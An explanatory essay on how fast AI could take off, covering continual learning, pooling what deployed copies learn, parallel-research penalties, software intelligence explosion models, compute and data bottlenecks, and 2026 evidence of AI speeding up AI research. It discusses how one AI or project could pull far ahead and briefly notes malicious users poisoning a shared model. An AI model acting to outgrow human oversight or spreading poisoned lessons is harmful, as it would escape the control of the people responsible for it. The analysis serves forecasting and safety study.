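By June 2025 Patel had concluded that language models lacked the ability to learn on the job. He thought people are useful mainly because they build up context and learn from small failures as they work, whereas models lost whatever they picked up in a session when it ended. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as well as a person does in any white-collar work. Once that happened, copies spread across the economy could combine their lessons, so that one AI was in effect learning every job at once. It might then become a superintelligence quite quickly, with no further improvement in algorithms. This route to fast takeoff depends on copies being able to pool what they learn, and does not require AIs to do AI research.

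The obstacle is continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after release. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, explains why it is hard. Training on new material overwrites the weights that held the old, a problem called catastrophic forgetting that researchers have known about for over 35 years. Developers therefore freeze a model's weights when they release it. They can mix old data into later training, or add a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, to the frozen ones. Adapters are better suited to small updates than to teaching a model a new occupation.

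Google's Nested Learning, published in November 2025, goes further by letting some parts of a network change quickly while others change slowly and keep older knowledge. The models Google tested had at most 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just makes a model forget a little less.

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning during 2026. In August 2026, Patel was still writing about it as something to come. Start-ups were raising money to build it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, described one, Noeri, which had raised $110 million and pitched investors on the claim that most AI is still "trained once and then frozen".

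Even if the copies' weights are frozen, a developer can pool what they learn by training the next version on records of what they did. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* forecast, wrote in a comment on Patel's June essay that he expects developers to do this more often, first weekly and then daily, until it gradually becomes continuous learning. He gave a 50% chance of reaching that point by the end of 2028, because he thinks AI researchers will be speeding up the work by then.

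### Whether numbers can make up for slow learning

AI models learn far less from each example than people do. Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, nearly a million times as many. Making models bigger would not close this gap, because under the Chinchilla scaling laws even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data to reach the same performance.

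The reply is that a model has to learn each thing only once. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on Patel's June essay, lists "learn once deploy many" among the tricks by which AIs will probably overcome their inefficiency. If an AI needs a thousand times as much practice as a person to learn a trade, a thousand copies can together learn as much in a year as one person does, provided they pool their experience without loss. OpenAI's hardware could already do the work of millions of people, so it could run enough copies to learn a common trade this way. Patel accepts much of this. He writes that developers can be "ludicrously inefficient" because the results are spread over billions of sessions.

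Merging works much less well for knowledge specific to one place. A thousand copies at a thousand companies learn a lot about accounting in general, but very little about why one company's Brazilian office files its invoices late. Some lessons also take a long time to learn and come from a single case. In a later essay, Patel points out that a real-world decision may take months or years to show results, and that nobody can rerun it thousands of times with small changes to see which part worked.

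Greenblatt estimates that a human lifetime involves about 3 × 10^23 operations of computation, and he expects training runs of 10^27 operations soon. On his figures, an AI that learned as efficiently as a person with the same amount of computation could fit more than 3,000 lifetimes of learning into one such run, and would be vastly superhuman almost at once. He takes this as a reason to expect that the first AIs to automate AI research will still learn less efficiently than people, or will need more computation to learn as much from each experience.

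### Who gains from pooled experience

In December 2025 Patel argued that pooling what copies learn would not produce a runaway leader. The first thousand copies to work as consultants would each learn a great deal and the next thousand less, and he doubted that the millionth would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed. This limit arises because copies run out of new things to learn, whereas in the merging experiments averaging weakened lessons they had already learned. How soon copies run out depends on the job. Driving and scientific research are full of rare events that matter, so additional copies should remain useful for longer there than in consulting.

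He also expected continual learning to arrive in stages and to take another five to ten years to reach the human level. One lab would release a partial version, and the others would work out how it worked and improve on it. Earlier advantages that people expected to be self-reinforcing, such as data from chatbot users, had done very little to reduce competition.

By August 2026 Patel's emphasis had changed. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he expects being ahead to bring greater returns once deployment becomes part of training. The best model would attract the most users and the hardest work, learn from both, and improve further. A laboratory that kept its best model in-house would fall behind on experience. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for four months before releasing it in June 2026, and under continual learning it would have missed four months of lessons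 from customers. Customers would also find it hard to switch, because they would have to give up an assistant with months of knowledge about their business.

Patel does not say what happened to the diminishing returns, but the two essays are easier to reconcile than they look. A leader with more users can keep extending its lead even as each additional user adds less. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's error rate is proportional to the number of deployed copies raised to the power −0.1. Ten times as many copies would then cut errors by about a fifth. That would be enough to win customers but little help in taking over the world. Competitors would also gain some of the improvement through distillation.

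Customers may also object to pooling. A bank may not want what its assistant learns to reach other banks. Patel expects laboratories to offer discounts to companies that allow pooling and perhaps to deny their best models to those that refuse. Pooling also exposes the shared model to sabotage, since a malicious user could try to teach it something harmful that would then spread to every copy.

Patel concedes that merging many separately updated versions into one model may be harder than updating a single customer's version, but he is confident that somebody will solve this. Until then, copies that learn also take more computation to run. Chips work efficiently only when they process many requests with the same weights at once. Patel roughly calculates that a model like DeepSeek V3 needs more than about 2,400. A large company could keep its own version that busy, but an individual with entirely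 personal weights might need a hundred times as much computation for the same work. A small adapter on shared weights would avoid most of that extra computation, if it could hold enough of what the copy had learned.

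## Whether more copies mean faster progress and a sudden takeoff

A million AI researchers would do less than a million times as much research as one, because they would repeat each other's work, wait for each other's results and spend time keeping up with what the others had found. Economists often model this loss, the parallel-work penalty, by assuming that the speed of progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power λ (lambda), which is at most 1. A hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast if λ is 0.5, but only about 2.5 times as fast if λ is 0.2.

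Epoch AI's median estimate of 7 million human-equivalent workers is 700 times the combined staff of the leading AI companies. If those workers were as good at AI research as the staff, progress would be about 26 times as fast with a λ of 0.5, but less than four times as fast with a λ of 0.2. Nobody knows λ for copies of an AI. It could be lower than for people, because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, or higher, because they can hand over their work in full. The penalty applies only to adding researchers. One researcher who thinks a hundred times as fast has nobody to co-ordinate with, which is why people who expect a fast takeoff consider faster and smarter copies more important than extra ones.

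Under this rule, another researcher always helps a little. Amdahl's law is stricter, because the part of a job that can't be divided limits the total gain. In AI research, that part might be a training run that has to finish before anyone can study the result, or a judgement that only people can make. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the tasks that only people can do. In the model, better technology lets the same chips do more AI research and also shrinks the share of these human tasks. Because every task needs the others, copies can't make up for the human tasks by doing more of their own. Shrinking the human share therefore matters more, in the end, than the number of copies.

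### When AI research speeds itself up

On their own, extra copies bring a single jump in speed. In a software intelligence explosion, the gains would continue because the copies would improve AI software, the better software would let the same chips run more or better copies, and those copies would improve the software again. But ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones, which works against this loop.

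Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in a 2025 paper for the research nonprofit Forethought, express the balance as a number, r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. If r is below 1, each takes longer. In the usual growth model,

r = λ/(1 − φ)

where φ (phi) measures how past progress affects further progress. When φ is 1, a constant group of researchers improves software by the same percentage every year. When φ is lower, keeping up that percentage takes more and more researchers.

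Suppose λ is 0.5 and φ is 0.6, so that r is 1.25. Each doubling then takes about 7% less time than the last, and if the first takes six months, software becomes a thousand times more efficient in a little under four years. If φ is 0.4 instead, r is 0.83, each doubling takes about 7% longer, and the same gain takes seven years. So an r slightly above 1 means that progress accelerates, but not necessarily that takeoff will happen within months.

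Davidson and Tom Houlden, also in 2025, estimated r at between 0.4 and 3.6. They gave a software intelligence explosion about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

### Whether chips for experiments would run out

AI researchers need chips both to run on and to test their ideas. If the number of copies grows a thousandfold and the stock of chips stays fixed, each copy gets a thousandth as much computation for experiments. How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace testing, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, enough thinking can make up for scarce experiments, but if it is below 1, the shortage of experiments eventually limits progress. Small differences in σ change that limit a great deal. If thinking and experiments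 start with equal weight, even unlimited researchers can raise total research effort only fourfold when σ is 2/3, compared with 32-fold when σ is 5/6.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that time, so how far the companies shifted towards computation indicates how easily it replaces researchers. Measured this way, σ was 2.58, which makes computation and researchers good substitutes.

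But the models were growing too, so an experiment on a full-size model needed far more computation in 2024 than in 2014. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments at the scale of the latest models, the price of each had risen faster than wages, and their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The two estimates differ because they rest on different assumptions about whether small experiments show what will work in large models.

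The data cannot settle that. For the second estimate, Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computation as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. They warn that this practically holds the number of full-scale experiments constant, so the estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is also fragile, since σ came out at 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1, when they calculated the price of computation differently. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires φ to be above 1, and then human researchers alone would already be producing ever faster progress. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

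Davidson had given two replies to the compute objection in an essay a few months earlier. The first is that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments at a given level of ability. The second is that researchers with far more time to think could choose experiments more carefully, stop bad ones early, and concentrate on improvements that need little computation. The first reply, but not the second, is weaker if experiments have to match the scale of the newest models. As Whitfill and Wu point out, better algorithms make those models effectively bigger by the same proportion, so the number of full-scale experiments stays the same.

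Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked at Epoch AI before founding the start-up Mechanize, are more doubtful. Software improved while computing power was growing enormously, so it is hard to tell what researchers would have achieved without that growth. Their 2024 survey of research productivity, written with Anson Ho, found that returns to research may be high enough for an intelligence explosion, but the evidence was mixed. On Patel's podcast in 2025, they compared talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, trade, finance and much else. They accept that AI could make growth much faster, but they expect this to happen through automation across the whole economy, which needs factories, equipment and time.

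Physical limits are even stronger outside software. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that cognitive work accounts for about 70% of research effort in general. If equipment and physical labour stayed fixed, a hundredfold increase in cognitive work would raise research effort only about 25-fold, before counting any losses from doing the work in parallel.

### Whether data would run out

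Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) considers another possible limit. Developers now improve their training data largely by extracting what people already know, for instance by paying experts to demonstrate their work. Once AIs surpass the experts, they will have to construct better examples themselves, which is harder.

What the paper calls a "paradigm tax" could also slow progress. Today's models understand current AI methods partly because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them. An AI that invents a replacement has no such material to learn from, and a few papers of its own would not be enough, because it learns less from each example than a person does. It might match human researchers on existing methods but fall behind them on the new ones it invents.

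Forethought expects both problems to slow progress without preventing acceleration. If every step takes 50% longer, a step that would have been shorter than the one before is still shorter. This argument works if the percentage stays the same. Forethought gives reasons to expect that, but the percentage could rise if the quality of superhuman work becomes harder to check as the work improves. Forethought guesses that data problems would at most double the length of the explosion.

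The concession that most weakens its case is that some past software improvements work well only in models trained at large scale. If software would have improved only half as fast without growth in training compute, the estimate of r should be halved, which could "very plausibly block" an explosion. Halving 1.2, the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range, gives 0.6, well below 1.

### What AI has done to research so far

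By late 2026 there was evidence from inside the leading companies, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had the best access. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR found that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

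Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers would have to work about ten times as fast to double the speed of AI progress, though she is very uncertain. Better models come from more training compute as well as better software, so software progress would have to be two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments contribute equally to software progress, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find sooner when research moves faster, which raises her estimate to about ten. She stresses that this is like giving each researcher ten days for every day outside, which is very different from giving each one nine colleagues. With a λ of 0.5, achieving the same speedup with extra people would take a hundred times the staff.

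The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, that METR's result may instead reflect Anthropic getting the same one-time gain that OpenAI had a year earlier. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents for that. METR's estimate does fall to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR had other reasons for crediting AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't choose between the explanations with much confidence.

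Code output is easier to measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. In a July analysis that some colleagues disagree with, METR's Thomas Kwa calculates that if coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helped with nothing else, eight times the code means about √8, or 2.8, times the output per researcher. Kwa (2026) then allows for the share of progress that depends on computation, and gets about 1.8 times for research and development as a whole. Under Amdahl's law, if researchers could use code only in fixed proportion to their other work, faster coding could at most have doubled their output, including their code. The eightfold rise is therefore evidence against so strict a limit, unless much of the new code is padding or barely useful.

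That exception is serious, because in a METR experiment from early 2025, ten open-source developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines of code to finish a task when they could use AI. If padding inflates Anthropic's code by the middle estimate, 1.83, the eightfold rise is about 4.4-fold without it, and the same formula gives about 2.1 times the output per researcher. Kwa doubts that padding accounts for much more than a factor of two, because most of the growth came after AI was already writing the majority of the code.

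OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) draws on the company's own records and surveys. OpenAI estimated that between March and October its agents went from finishing 23% to 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% of those that would take four to eight hours (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). Researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate, so the gains may not come entirely from better models. Success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex programming for the systems that run models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

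By then, OpenAI's average researcher was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day, eleven times as much as before. Grendel1209 (2026), a pseudonymous reader commenting on the report in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, noticed that experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off even as agent use and the amount of code rose sharply. A shortage of chips for experiments would produce this pattern. An earlier OpenAI report had shown experiments at a record level in August, but computation had also grown, so The Rundown AI could not tell how much the agents had contributed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's report as finding no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. Anthropic's redactions include the details about bottlenecks.

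Progress could still speed up with a constant number of experiments if the experiments were better, as Davidson's reply supposes. The evidence on whether AI agents can improve them is mixed. In interviews recounted by The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. Even excellent judgement would not make extra copies more useful, since a thousand copies making the same good choice would achieve no more than one.

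### Copying among many owners

Growth could accelerate greatly without putting any single project in charge, a view Robin Hanson has held since long before modern AI. His *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper from around 2000, models an economy in which machines take over human jobs. Factories can make machine workers as fast as they can make computers, so the economy can reinvest its output in more workers, and growth rises by a factor of ten or more. His *Economics of the Singularity* (2008) adds a historical argument. Farming and then industry each made the world economy double dozens or hundreds of times faster than before, and another step of that size would cut the doubling time from about fifteen years to weeks or months.

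An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, so Hanson's scenario is a fast takeoff by most standards. But he disputes that a single project would outgrow the rest of the world. In *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about a society of uploads, many firms and groups of copies buy hardware, compete for work and drive wages down towards the cost of running a copy. Anyone who has a useful upload and enough money can make more copies of it, and competitors trade with each other for what they can't make themselves. A project that tried to outgrow the world alone would have to make everything it could otherwise get through trade.

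A sharp exchange with Yudkowsky in December 2008 concerned whether separate AIs can trade what they have learned. Yudkowsky had argued that this would be difficult even for two AIs with the same code. If each sees an apple and forms its own concept of it, their later thoughts about apples are in effect written in different languages. He thought trade would be much harder between AIs with different designs, so a programmer would find it easier to let a new system learn from raw examples than to import another system's knowledge.

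In "Shared AI Wins", Hanson replied that most technologies begin with a confusing variety of designs and then settle on standards. Inventors who stick with unusual designs lose out because they can't use what everyone else produces. AIs that could share what they learn would therefore beat those that couldn't, and the eventual leaders would belong to a community of compatible systems.

Each was partly right. Nearly all leading language models now use the transformer design, and start-ups routinely build on weights another company has published. Yudkowsky thought programmers would not bother to import this kind of off-the-shelf knowledge. But laboratories still can't merge each other's models, and even copies of one model lose some of what they learned when a developer averages their weights. Most knowledge passes between rivals through distillation, published papers and staff who change jobs,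 all of which take time.

A delay matters more when progress is faster, which gives the fast-takeoff side a good reply to Hanson. Patel estimates that open models trail closed ones by four months. A lead of that length makes the leader's software about 26% more efficient if efficiency doubles every year, but sixteen times as efficient if it doubles every month. A leader that kept its best models for internal research would also prevent rivals from distilling them. Hanson's community of AIs could therefore stay close in ability through years of ordinary progress, yet one could pull far ahead of the rest during a software intelligence explosion.

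### Why gradual need not mean slow

Paul Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with around 3% recently. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because people would build and use weaker AIs before stronger ones. Weaker AIs can be copied too, so one that was mediocre at research but cheap to run in large numbers would already be speeding up the economy and AI development by the time a brilliant one was built.

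Christiano also argues that a newly trained model should be compared with the one its owner could have trained six months earlier, which the owner could also have run in large numbers. Without that comparison, the end of a training run looks like a sudden jump, because a model can go from useless to excellent within days of training and its owner can then start millions of copies. Finnveden's calculation that mediocre AIs would be plentiful before good ones supports Christiano's argument.

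One reply is that human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, but only humans built a technological civilisation, so a small improvement in AI might also have enormous effects. Christiano responds that evolution was not selecting for the ability to develop technology, whereas AI developers constantly select for usefulness and are unlikely to overlook a small improvement that would make AI much more useful.

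In a 2020 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo made a stronger objection to measuring takeoff by economic output. Businesses adopt new tools slowly and governments restrict them, while AI research inside a laboratory needs no customers. A software intelligence explosion could finish in a data centre before it had much effect on world output. It would then fail Christiano's test even if each model was only somewhat better than the last. The 2026 evidence fits this objection fairly well, since the clearest signs of acceleration come from inside AI companies.

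Christiano used "slow takeoff" to mean that AI would transform the world sooner, because weaker systems would have large effects first. People often take the term as a forecast that there will be plenty of time, but growth can pass his test and still leave little time to react. If output doubles in four years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, all the remaining doublings fit into the next four years.
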